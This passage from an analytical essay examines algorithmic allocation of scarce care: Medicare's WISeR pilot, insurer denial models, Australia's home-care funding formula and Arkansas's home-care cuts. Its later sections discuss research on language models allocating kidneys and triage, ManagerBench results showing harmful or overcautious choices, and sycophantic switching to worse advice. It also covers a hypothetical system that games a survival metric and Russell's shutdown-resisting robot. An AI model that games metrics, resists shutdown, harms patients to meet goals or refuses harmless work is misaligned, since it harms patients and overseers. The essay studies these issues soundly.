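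It will be hard to tell from spending alone whether WISeR works. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* notes that skin substitutes dominate spending on the selected services, mainly because their prices have risen, and prior authorisation does not affect prices. On the day the pilot began, CMS also changed what it pays for skin substitutes nationwide, which it expects to cut spending on them by nearly 90 per cent in 2026. Spending in the six states could therefore fall sharply even if the reviewers achieved nothing. Federal Budget IQ's *WISeR Medicare Decision Technology Kicks Off* reports that CMS will also monitor adverse events, hospital admissions and deaths. These measures would be more informative, but no results appear to be public yet.

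### Badly chosen objective or intended saving

These systems have defensible aims. Most people would rather recover at home if they safely can, and unnecessary treatment can harm patients. The subcommittee acknowledged studies in which Medicare Advantage members used less care after leaving the hospital than people in traditional Medicare and did as well or better, although most of the data are from 2018 or earlier. CMS says that Medicare spent as much as $5.8 billion on low-value care in 2022. The law behind WISeR, cited in CMS's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), allows pilots that reduce spending "while preserving or enhancing the quality of care".

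It is less clear that the insurers were trying to use scarce care well and simply chose a poor measure. When a patient lost days in a nursing home, no other patient was waiting for those days, as patients wait for a liver. The insurer kept the money it saved and could use it for lower premiums, extra benefits or profit.

One way to tell the difference is to look at which errors a company counts. In 2019 CVS tested a learned model that could approve admissions automatically but could not deny them. Its developers compared a setting that would "maximize savings" with one that would "maximize auto-approvals". On nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests, the first saved a net total of about $3.6 million, while the second lost more than $400,000. The developers defined a "mistake" as an automatic approval of a request that staff thought the company should have denied, and weighed the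 cost of these mistakes against savings in staff time. They did not count patients who went without necessary care. CVS first used the model for real admissions in 2023, and says that it kept trying to approve more requests automatically.

In March 2022, CVS set aside a plan to reduce the number of requests needing prior authorisation, because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". Later that year it estimated that denying 225,000 facility claims had saved $2.5 billion across all its insurance business, while automating up to 174,000 approvals would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs. Saving money on care was clearly part of the purpose at CVS, and a better algorithm would not have changed that. Insurers can also restrict care to save money without an algorithm. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by more than half between 2020 and 2022, after training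 sessions that stressed how much these hospitals cost, and the subcommittee found no evidence that predictive software was responsible.

The evidence about UnitedHealthcare is more ambiguous. In 2021 the company tested a model that sorted requests into automatic approvals and cases for human review. Reviews became faster and denials increased. According to the company's minutes, denials increased because reviewers found evidence against requests that they had previously missed. That may be true, since a more careful check would catch more unneeded care if doctors were requesting it. In late 2022 a working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to end in an appeal. The group said it wanted to make the right decision earlier, but a company could also use such a tool to review carefully only the cases likely to be appealed.

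Independent doctors could help settle this by reviewing a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. The inspector general did so for requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019, and found that 13 per cent met Medicare's coverage rules. For nH Predict, researchers would also need to know what happened to patients after payment stopped, especially those whose doctors had asked for more time. If many of them fell or returned to hospital, a company that had simply chosen the wrong objective would have good reason to change it. The records that UnitedHealth must now hand over in the Lokken case may show whether anyone at the company checked what happened to these patients.

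## Home-care formulas that assessors cannot overrule

UnitedHealthcare says that doctors, not software, decide what it covers. In Australia's home-care programme, by contrast, a formula has decided since November 2025 how much funding an older person gets, and the assessor who interviewed that person can't change the result. The government wanted people with the same needs to get the same help. But two people can give the same answers in an interview and still need different amounts of help, and an assessor who notices this can no longer adjust their funding.

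### From an interview to a funding level

The programme, Support at Home, pays for services that let older people stay at home instead of moving to a nursing home. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire about physical, cognitive and social needs. It includes 11 clinically validated tests, which the assessor uses when relevant. One algorithm then uses the answers to set the funding level, and another uses them to set a priority category, which affects how long the applicant waits for the money.

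The eight funding levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to the Hindustan Times article *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A person placed one level too low loses about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

According to papers released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, the funding algorithm uses three things: what the person can do, how well existing help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make their care more complicated than other people's. Suppose two women cannot shower alone, but one has a daughter who helps her every morning. That woman has less unmet need and may get a lower funding level. A further illness might count as a compounding factor and raise either woman's level.

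The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the tool a "rules-based algorithm". That description fits the first two steps, which the government's Aged Care Rules spell out. The third step uses regression equations that do not appear in the rules, so the tool is best described as fixed rules combined with a statistical score.

Ideally, the developers would have checked what care people with different needs received and whether they did well on it, but the Hindustan Times article says there is no public evidence that anyone did. Instead, experts used people's answers to estimate how much support they would need. Expert opinion is probably a better target than past spending, but experts disagree, and nobody has shown that these estimates were right.

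The article also warns that the tests' errors compound. If each of the 11 tests were right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all 11 would be right for only 57 per cent of people. This calculation overstates the problem, because assessors don't use every test on everyone and a small error may not change the funding level.

### How assessors lost the override

A new edition of the assessors' manual, for use from 1 November 2025, limited overrides to a few situations, such as recommending end-of-life care, short-term restorative care or a nursing home. For continuing help at home, assessors must accept the tool's result and can't, for example, raise level 3 to level 4. The software still has an override function that prompts them for a reason, but the department told the organisations that employ assessors that it would monitor use of the function. The department made no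 exception for First Nations people, though it advised assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests.

The department's legal reason was that the rules prescribe criteria for each level and leave no room for an assessor to choose another. Its moral reason was that the formula gives the same funding to people with similar characteristics and needs. The moral argument deserves weight because funding is limited, and an assessor who is generous to one person may leave less for somebody else. The government pays several organisations to carry out assessments, so without a common rule an applicant's funding could depend on which one sent the assessor. Families who argue well might also get more than others.

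The department does not say in its talking points how much assessors' decisions had varied. The formula also guarantees the same result only when assessors record the same answers. Two assessors could interview the same man and disagree about whether he needs help dressing, which might change the level he gets. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department has blamed assessors for inappropriate results. If their answers are often wrong, funding under the formula is less consistent than the department claims. Otherwise, the formula is the more likely source of the bad results, and assessors are well placed to notice them.

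To reassure assessors, the department pointed out that it had built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data and found that fewer than 3 per cent of participants had taken the tests for incontinence or depression, probably because the others did not meet the criteria. So the trial had at most about 660 results from each test.

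Taylor Fry mainly assessed whether the data suited a system that would work alongside human funding decisions. The firm advised trialling such a system before it affected anyone's funding, and did not examine whether it would perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker. The department later cited more than 200,000 further assessments from 2024–25 that it had used to change the algorithm. These could have served as a trial if someone had compared the formula's results with assessors' judgements, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

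### Complaints and the Ombudsman's findings

About 800 people had asked for a review of their assessments by the time the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was looking into the tool. That number is a poor guide to how often the formula is wrong, because applicants have 28 days to ask and often do not know which answers led to their result.

Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports one family's complaint that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. By then, she might need much more help than the assessor had recorded. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, and figures from earlier in the year showed that more than 6,400 had died waiting. These figures do not show how many people the wait harmed. The formula did not create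 the queue, but the priority category helps determine who waits longest.

The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool among several features of the programme that often accelerated older people's decline. The others included long waits, higher prices and the charges people pay towards their care, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm the tool caused. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had been turned into a prescriptive algorithm.

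Iain Anderson, the Ombudsman, published a 104-page report on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that the law did not let assessors replace the system's decisions, even when they thought a result clinically inappropriate. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* reports that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the clinical qualifications it required. Unqualified assessors would be a reason for caution about letting assessors overrule the formula, but they would also make the answers fed into it less reliable.

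Anderson also found that the department's trials and consultations had covered earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He compared the system with the recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an automated government scheme that had wrongly calculated people's debts. The department had not met two of the recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). One called for a way to seek review, plain explanations and public access to the rules and algorithms. The other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

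Anderson called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, a departmental official had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model", since independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be right, because even a simple equation is a black box to someone who can't see it. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce people's results.

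The inquiry did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. In April, MND Australia, a charity that represents people with motor neurone disease, had warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry confined to complaints could miss the central issue, the algorithm itself. According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, Anderson did say that many of the results in question were inappropriate. His report is strong evidence that the department could not justify its confidence in the formula and had no adequate way to correct mistakes, but much weaker evidence of how many mistakes the formula makes.

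### Narrow review or a general override

Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important was to change the law so that assessment delegates, who formally approve each decision, could replace a result with their own when it was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. Anderson also called for stronger audits, clearer explanations of how to seek a review, and a full review of the legislation and the rules behind the algorithm. The department "noted" the proposal for an override and pointed to a narrower process of its own.

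The government had announced plans for that process in July. CareVision's *Government Plans Human Review Pathway for Complex Aged Care Assessments* (2026) describes it as a way for clinical delegates to refer complex cases to the department. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said he expected assessment organisations rather than families to start these referrals, in "a very small number of cases". Anderson doubted that this would be enough. On 16 October the government announced a stronger review for certain decisions. Anderson welcomed it but still asked for changes to the law. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027.

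The government has also commissioned an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities, and plans to publish it in the first half of 2027. In November 2026, a Senate committee's interim report made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

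Referring cases to the department would keep decisions more uniform than letting assessors override the formula, because one office would decide all the referred cases. But referral would be slower, and it would leave the final decision to officials who had not met the applicant, even when the reason for the referral was something only the assessor saw.

### Arkansas's cuts to home-care hours

In 2016, Arkansas also stopped letting its nurses decide how many hours of home care each person needed. Its Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays carers to help older and disabled people at home with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. Under the new system, nurses filled in a long questionnaire, and a fixed formula with no learned component sorted people into groups. Everyone in a group got the same number of hours, and nurses could not add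 more.

Many severely disabled people lost hours of help although their condition had not improved. Tammy Dobbs has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair, and needs help to get out of bed and use the toilet. The formula cut her help from 56 hours a week to 32, a loss of nearly three and a half hours a day.

Bradley Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy, was among the people who sued the state with help from Legal Aid of Arkansas. The litigation exposed two errors in the software. The supplier had used a version of the formula that did not properly account for diabetes, and had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people, most of whom got fewer hours than the correct formula would have given them.

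The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in the plaintiffs' favour in 2017. In May 2018 a trial judge barred the state from using the formula because officials had not given the public proper notice of the change. That ruling concerned procedure, so it did not settle whether the formula would have been fair if the supplier had coded it correctly. The state moved to a different assessment system in 2019.

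If nurses had kept raising the hours of people with cerebral palsy, officials would have had a reason to examine how the formula treated that condition, even though the overrides would not have revealed the coding errors directly. The reasons that Australian assessors enter when they override a result could serve the same purpose. By discouraging overrides, the department lost an easy way to learn about the formula's mistakes. Anderson found that the department also made too little use of complaints.

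### Thresholds as a way to control enrolment

A formula that has no coding errors and applies the same rule to everyone can still exclude people who need help. In 2025 Upturn, an American non-profit that studies technology in public services, compared the eligibility algorithms of five states and found that they gave different results for the same person. States run their own programmes and may legitimately differ in how generous they are, but the comparison shows that the results depend on policy as well as on the applicant's condition. A person who fails one state's test may therefore need care as much as someone who passes another's.

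Upturn also found evidence that states could adjust the thresholds to control enrolment. Suppose a state gives home care to every applicant who scores at least 10 points. If 4,000 people reach that score and 3,100 score at least 11, raising the threshold by one point removes 900 people from the programme, even though neither their health nor the questionnaire has changed.

A state with a fixed budget has to limit who gets care, and a published threshold may be fairer than a waiting list that never moves. The problem is presenting a budget decision as a finding about what people need. Someone who learns that she scored 10 may conclude that she is not disabled enough for help, when the state has decided not to pay for people like her. An assessor with an override could make some of those 900 people eligible again. But overrides would weaken the state's control over spending, so officials have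 a reason to prefer formulas that nobody can overrule.

There is no comparable evidence that Australian officials set their formula to save money. The Greens senator who chaired the Senate inquiry, Penny Allman-Payne, accused the system of rationing care. Another member of parliament, Rebekha Sharkie, said the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, although the sector could have served 30,000 more people. Rae blamed the underspending on providers being slower than expected to meet demand. If Sharkie's figures are right, a shortage of money is a weaker reason to refuse someone a higher level when her assessor thinks she needs it.

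### Compared with assessors' discretion

Assessors who decide freely make mistakes too. Suppose ten people give the same answers to a questionnaire. Nine of them need level 4, and the tenth needs level 7 because of something the questionnaire does not cover. The formula gives all ten level 4. Assessors can see what each person needs, but they choose the right level 60 per cent of the time and are otherwise one level too high or too low. In the last row of the table, an assessor can override the formula only when her own judgement differs from it by at least two levels.

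| Who decides | People at the right level, on average | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | 6 of 10 | One level |
| Formula | 9 of 10 | Three levels |
| Formula, with an override for large differences | **9.6 of 10** | **One level** |

The formula is right more often than the assessors, which supports the case for consistency. But its one mistake is large and will recur whenever someone like the tenth person applies. The limited override corrects that mistake without bringing back the assessors' small disagreements over the other nine people.

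Real assessors would do worse than this. Some would misjudge people by two levels or more, and others might raise someone's level because a family was upset or because their employer wanted satisfied clients. An override also helps only people whose assessors notice the problem and are willing to act on it. How well overrides work depends on how often assessors make large errors compared with how often the questionnaire misses something important.

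Australia's independent review could measure both. Two qualified assessors could separately interview the same few hundred applicants and choose a level for each without seeing the formula's result. If the assessors disagreed with each other about as much as they disagreed with the formula, the department's case for consistency would be much stronger. If they usually agreed with each other that the formula was wrong, making them accept its result would be hard to justify. The reviewers could then follow the applicants for a year to see whether those the assessors thought had too little funding were more likely to fall, go into hospital or move to a nursing home.

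## Language models as allocators, and the case of a more capable system

The Australian formula can use only the answers that an assessor enters. A large language model, the kind of learned model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a patient's whole file and recommend in plain English who should come first. It also doesn't need a written objective. A hospital could ask it which of two patients should get a kidney, and the weight it gave to age or drinking would come from its training, perhaps without anyone having chosen it.

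Researchers have measured these weights by giving models invented cases or past records. Most of the experiments on scarce treatment concern kidneys. They are tests and don't show that patients were harmed. But hospitals are interested in using language models this way. *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation had announced work on using them in organ allocation.

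### Two patients and one kidney

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked language models which of two patients should get a kidney and compared their answers with people's. In one experiment, each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and either had no other major illness or was in remission from skin cancer. That makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs.

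The models agreed with the 289 human respondents about which two kinds of patient should come first and which two should come last, but not about the rest. People generally cared more about age than about drinking, but they might still choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. If a 70-year-old who hardly drinks and a 30-year-old who drinks heavily need the same kidney, the decision could depend on which company's model the hospital uses.

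In other scenarios, the models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work after the transplant, and less weight to time on the waiting list. Nobody had told the models to maximise life-years or this kind of social usefulness.

The models' choices also showed less disagreement than people's did. In a set of 14 choices, people went against the majority 17 per cent of the time, while the models did so between 0.2 and 6 per cent of the time. When the researchers added the option of tossing a coin, people used it regularly and the models hardly ever did. If the public is split 60 to 40 over a type of case, a model that behaves like this will give the kidney to the same kind of patient nearly every time.

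Further training helped somewhat. After Dickerson and colleagues trained one model on 3,960 choices by 132 people, its accuracy in predicting the same people's other choices rose from 58 to 77 per cent. A decision tree, a much simpler model that anyone can read, reached 78 per cent. The retrained models also began to choose a coin toss, but in more than 60 per cent of those cases the person had made a definite choice.

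Newer models sometimes choose to flip a coin. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning before answering. Of two patients who needed a kidney, one had no unhealthy habits and the other had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs, which may have contributed to the kidney failure. About 68 per cent of people gave the kidney to the first patient. The models did so in 9 per cent of answers with reasoning and 25 per cent without it, and mostly chose the coin flip instead. They agreed with people that the second patient was responsible for the habit, but rated it as more unfair to decide on that basis, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.9 for people.

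Hosseini and colleagues think the scenario explains the difference from the earlier result, because the two patients were alike in everything except blame. The models were also newer, so it is hard to separate the effect of the scenario from that of the models. Disagreeing with the majority isn't necessarily a fault, since Harris would also have drawn lots. The experiment did not vary age, so we don't know whether newer models still favour the young as strongly as the DeepSeek models did. Neither experiment tested how models treat disabled patients, which is a serious gap because quality weights affect these patients so much.

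### Consistency and demographic bias

Murray and colleagues used real records from the American kidney waiting list. For each of 20 kidneys, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro ranked 15 compatible candidates, and the researchers repeated the task with the candidates in different orders. They gave each candidate a score, from 14 points for first place down to 0 for last, to compare whole rankings instead of only the first choices. GPT-4o was the least consistent of the three models.

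The results also depended on which facts the models were given. When the researchers left out blood type, height and weight, GPT-4o and Claude chose women more often than their share of the candidates would suggest, and Gemini chose men more often. In a separate test, the researchers asked whether a kidney suited a patient under three criteria for height, weight and blood type. GPT-4o was right 69 per cent of the time when it was not given the criteria and 88 per cent when it was, while a fixed rule that applied them would have been right every time.

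Isaac Kohane, a professor at Harvard Medical School, tested how language models triage patients, using 200 pairs of simulated cases. He decided which patient in each pair should come first, then asked GPT-4, Gemini and Claude to do the same. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that all three did well on the simple cases but agreed with him much less when both patients were acutely ill. GPT-4 sometimes contradicted itself. Showing the models examples of his decisions made GPT-4 more consistent and Claude less so. Agreement with one doctor is weak evidence that a model chose correctly, but giving different answers to the same question is a problem even if the doctor was wrong.

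A patient's background can change a language model's advice even when the medical facts stay the same. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises an experiment by Omar and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They wrote 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency cases, changing only the patient's social and demographic description, and collected more than 1.7 million answers from nine models. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having high incomes.

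Some of these groups got more care, unlike the Black patients whose needs the cost-based model underestimated. More care isn't necessarily better for them, because an unnecessary procedure can hurt the patient, and such procedures use resources that somebody else needs. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) found that language models triaged emergency patients much better than older machine-learning methods, but that they tended not to assign the highest level of urgency and many favoured some demographic groups. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, so a hospital would have to repeat the tests on the model it planned to use.

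### How models trade lives against one another

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested whether a model's choices fit a single scale of values. The researchers made 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot". For each model, they gave every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the larger the difference between two outcomes' utilities, the more reliably the model picked the outcome with the higher utility. The utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as picking A over B, B over C, and C over A.

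To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

The model treats two groups as equally valuable when it assigns them equal utility. If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life has the same utility as about ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The researchers reported roughly this exchange rate for GPT-4o. With QALYs as the unit, GPT-4o also assigned higher utility to its own well-being than to that of a middle-class American.

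The curve doesn't match any of the ethical positions on health care. On it, the step from 10 lives to 100 is equal to the step from 100 to 1,000, while a utilitarian would count the second step as ten times larger. But the utilities reflect how reliably a model chooses, so the curve may only show that the model chooses 1,000 lives over 100 about as reliably as it chooses 100 over 10.

The main criticism is that the models had to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) had GPT-4o compare the same countries on a scale with a neutral option, and the model chose "no preference" for every pair. Without the neutral option, it again ranked some countries above others. Economists often use forced choices, and defenders of the method point out that someone who is indifferent will choose each side about equally often. GPT-4o did not, so it seems to have had some bias, though the bias appeared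 only when there was no neutral option. This matters for health care because software that must choose one patient for one bed usually has no neutral option either, unless its designers allow it to draw lots.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect what a model does in other tasks. Seven newer models again made consistent choices, including choices about saving the lives of people from different countries. The researchers then asked each model to write essays and other texts for a competition, and said that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model won. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the text written for the model's favoured outcome 51 per cent of the time, about what chance would give. Telling a model to try hard produced the better text 77 per cent of the time.

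This is good evidence against the idea that these models work towards hidden goals about whose lives to save. It is less reassuring about allocation, where a hospital would ask the model to choose between people directly. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also found that more capable models choose more consistently between realistic tasks, so that part of the original result has held up on newer models. The ten-to-one exchange rate came from GPT-4o and one way of asking, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to current models.

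### When the user's goal conflicts with the patient's interests

An insurer or hospital might give a language model a business goal and let it decide how to meet that goal. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tests this with scenarios from 11 fields, including health care and insurance. In each scenario, one option meets the goal but harms people, and the other protects them but misses the goal. The scenarios add pressure, for example by describing the harm as rare and hard to trace or by mentioning that competitors already accept it. In a control set, the harmful option damages only cheap objects such as furniture, so a sensible manager would choose it.

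| Model | Avoided harming people | Met the goal when only objects were at risk | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 7% | 98% | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% | **67** |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 87% | 44% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | **96%** | 13% | 23 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two, which is low if either is low. GPT-4o harmed people in more than half the scenarios, even though the models' ratings of harm generally agreed with people's. Claude Sonnet 4 nearly always protected people, but it usually protected the furniture too. Adding a sentence that stressed the goal made some models much more likely to cause harm.

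These models are all out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about the models a hospital could buy now. Unlike triage, the test also gives every model a harmless option. If two patients need the same bed, a model that refuses to harm anyone cannot choose between them.

Kohane gives a simpler example of how an employer's goal can change medical advice. A researcher told GPT-4 about a short boy who had low growth hormone levels with no clear cause. Asked to answer as a specialist in children's hormones, GPT-4 recommended treatment with growth hormone. Asked to answer as an insurer's representative, it gave a scientific argument for refusing it. This is one case with an old model, and a human expert could also have argued either side. But an insurer could now get a plausible argument for every refusal at almost no cost.

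Current models still have a version of this problem. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 on 450 cases involving older adults, children and animals. A simulated caregiver asked for advice, sometimes adding that they preferred a clinically worse option. When Claude Sonnet 5 gave good advice at first, it switched to inappropriate care within five exchanges in 70 per cent of cases if the caregiver preferred the worse option, compared with 19 per cent if the caregiver expressed no preference. The preference raised the switching rate for every model, by 10 to 51 percentage points.

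Another language model judged most of the answers, which is a weakness, but two medical trainees who reviewed 60 of the conversations also found more switching. In the cases about older people, the effect was similar whether the patient or the patient's adult child made the request. An older woman has a strong claim to refuse treatment for herself, but her son's wish for less trouble does not give him the same claim to refuse it for her. Companies train these models partly to satisfy the user, whose approval is a reasonable proxy for whether the model helped them but not for whether it helped a patient who is not in the conversation.

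### An incomplete goal in a more capable system

In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the options. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell are concerned about systems that can devise their own options while pursuing a goal that leaves out something people care about. A weak system has few ways to pursue such a goal, so it can do only limited damage. A more capable system can consider many more plans and predict their effects better. Some of those plans will raise the measured quantity by sacrificing whatever the goal left out. If the system picks the plan with the highest score, it may well pick one that its designers never considered.

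*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) quotes Bostrom's best-known illustration, a machine whose top goal is to make paperclips and which turns first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off, so preventing people from switching it off would serve its goal, even though nobody gave it a goal of staying on. Neither machine needs to be conscious or hostile to behave this way. The argument assumes that the system searches widely for ways to raise a number, and Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that the preferences language models express do not work like that.

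Suppose a health service tells a capable system to raise five-year survival among a clinic's 1,000 patients. Of these, 900 are fit and have a 90 per cent chance of surviving. The other 100 are frail and have a 40 per cent chance with the clinic's care or 20 per cent without it. The table shows the results the system could achieve by different methods.

| What the system does | Survival among patients counted | People alive after five years |
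|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 85% | 850 |
| Improves the care of frail patients, raising their survival to 50% | 86% | **860** |
| Discourages doctors from referring half of the frail patients | 87.4% | 840 |
| Reclassifies all frail patients so that they no longer count | 90% | 850 |
| Reclassifies them and moves their care to fit patients, raising fit patients' survival to 91% | **91%** | 839 |

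The highest-scoring plan leaves the fewest people alive, and the one that saves the most people has nearly the lowest score. The last three plans are available to the system only when someone lets it edit records, write to doctors and schedule staff as well as rank patients for an operation.

Upturn's evidence on home-care thresholds suggests that people can already control numbers by changing classifications. There appears to be no documented case of health care allocation software finding this method by itself, so the idea that it could do so is conjecture.

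Parts of the plan to discourage referrals have been observed separately. GPT-4 wrote an insurer's argument for refusing treatment, and newer models gave worse advice when a caregiver wanted it. In both cases a person had asked. A system might start sending such arguments to doctors unprompted because fewer frail patients would improve its results, but this is conjecture.

Withholding care is the best documented step. Arkansas's formula cut disabled people's hours of help, and the UK's liver score passed over younger adults who had more years to gain. But those systems applied rules or models to decisions officials had handed to them, and did not work out that withholding care would help them reach a target. Resistance to correction is conjecture too. Australian officials, not the software, stopped assessors from overriding the home-care formula. A system that advised officials to block overrides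 because they lowered its score would be much closer to Russell's example.

### Good intentions and institutional limits

One objection is that current language models understand what people normally mean. If a hospital asked a model to raise survival, the model would probably recognise that the hospital didn't want it to reclassify dying patients. In Dickerson and colleagues' experiments, where more than 90 per cent of people agreed about who should get a kidney, the models' answers matched theirs. This is some evidence against the view that these models take every instruction literally.

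However, models do not always avoid harms they understand. In ManagerBench, several models recognised the harmful option and chose it anyway. Hosseini and colleagues also found that models' judgements and choices differed, although the choices were arguably kinder than people's. The objection also applies only to systems that can interpret an instruction. Impact Pro predicted cost and could not recognise that the hospital cared about illness.

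Another objection is that institutions limit what any system can do. Hospital software cannot reclassify patients unless someone gives it permission to change their records, and doctors, auditors, courts and journalists can all intervene. These limits make the more extreme scenarios much less likely, but they often work slowly. Although Stanford's managers dropped their vaccine formula soon after residents protested, the liver score still has its five-year limit more than a decade after a patient group warned about it. A system that changed its methods every week could do a lot of harm before such a slow review caught up.

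Hospitals could add a second model to check the first. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) simulates a disaster in which several language models share the work of assigning scarce hospital beds, with a separate audit stage. It notes that the audit might catch a bias that a single model checking itself would miss. But an audit that isn't really independent, or that can cover only a few of the decisions, might create a false sense of safety. Restricting a system's permissions is a simpler protection, because it works even when nobody notices a bad plan.

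### Whether extinction distracts from present injustice

People often use Bostrom's argument to support the claim that AI could cause human extinction. Jecker and colleagues object that this claim attracts headlines and diverts attention from harms happening now, especially to disadvantaged groups. They want people to weigh the risk of extinction alongside other dangers, not ignore it. They note that many warnings come from leaders of technology companies, who have a financial interest in how the public debates AI. They also note that nobody can estimate the risk from past cases, the way insurers estimate the risk of ordinary accidents.

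Jecker and colleagues also criticise longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. They warn that a theory that maximises some distant good can seem to justify sacrificing people alive today. This closely resembles the complaint against a health service that gives up on its older patients to raise a total. The warning about maximising is fair, but it does not show that the danger to future people is small. Showing that talk of extinction diverts attention would take evidence that money or regulators' time had moved from present harms to distant ones.

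The philosopher Leonard Fleck agrees with Jecker and colleagues. In *AI diagnoses terminal illness care limits: just, or just stingy?* (2024), he calls the focus on speculative long-term risks "ethically distracting and ethically dangerous", particularly in health care. He is concerned that the cost of new medical technologies, which save and improve lives, is becoming unsustainable, threatens other public spending and makes the distribution of care more unjust.

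An accurate forecast isn't enough to decide whether a patient should get a treatment. If a model predicts that a dying patient will live three weeks with or without an expensive drug, withholding the drug is easy to defend. But if the model predicts three months with the drug and two without it, somebody has to decide what the extra month is worth, and whether the savings will go to another patient or to an insurer's profits. The forecast could also be self-fulfilling if it leads doctors to withhold treatment, as can happen with patients in a coma.

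Someone who takes Bostrom and Russell seriously can reply that the present and future cases share a cause. Impact Pro's developer chose to predict cost, which insurers record for everyone, and the developers of the liver score stopped at five years because those data were available. In both cases an easily measured quantity replaced the real goal, and the people affected had little power to correct it. A more capable system could make the same mistake and have many more ways to act on it. On this view, studying today's failures is one of the better ways to prepare for later ones, and researchers who study present harms and those who study future ones have less reason to compete for attention than Jecker and colleagues suggest.

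The reply is convincing about those two cases, but less so about insurers that meant to save money, since their goal was not a mistake. It also doesn't answer Fleck, because people would still have to decide how much to spend on a patient's last months even if the system's goal left nothing out. Problems with the same cause may also need different remedies. Training Impact Pro to predict illness instead of cost would give more Black patients extra nursing now, but it would not stop a future system from resisting correction. Russell's proposal to keep a system uncertain about its objective addresses that danger, but it would not settle which measure of illness a hospital should use.

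## Changing what the system maximises

Training a model to predict illness instead of cost corrects a poor proxy, but a system can meet its goal exactly and still give older patients no treatment. In that case, someone has to change the goal or limit what the system may do to reach it.

### What a place for an older patient costs

Suppose a hospital has 100 places for a treatment and 300 patients who need it. Half are younger and would gain 12 years each, and half are older and would gain 6. If n places go to older patients, the total is

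life-years = 12 × (100 − n) + 6 × n = 1,200 − 6n.

Each place that goes to an older patient therefore costs six life-years.

| Rule | Places for older patients | Life-years | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most life-years | 0 | **1,200** | – |
| At least 30% for older patients | 30 | 1,020 | 15% |
| Lottery with chances in proportion to gain | 33 on average | 1,000 | 17% |
| Equal shares, or a lottery with equal chances | 50 | 900 | 25% |
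| Older patients' years count more than double | 100 | 600 | 50% |
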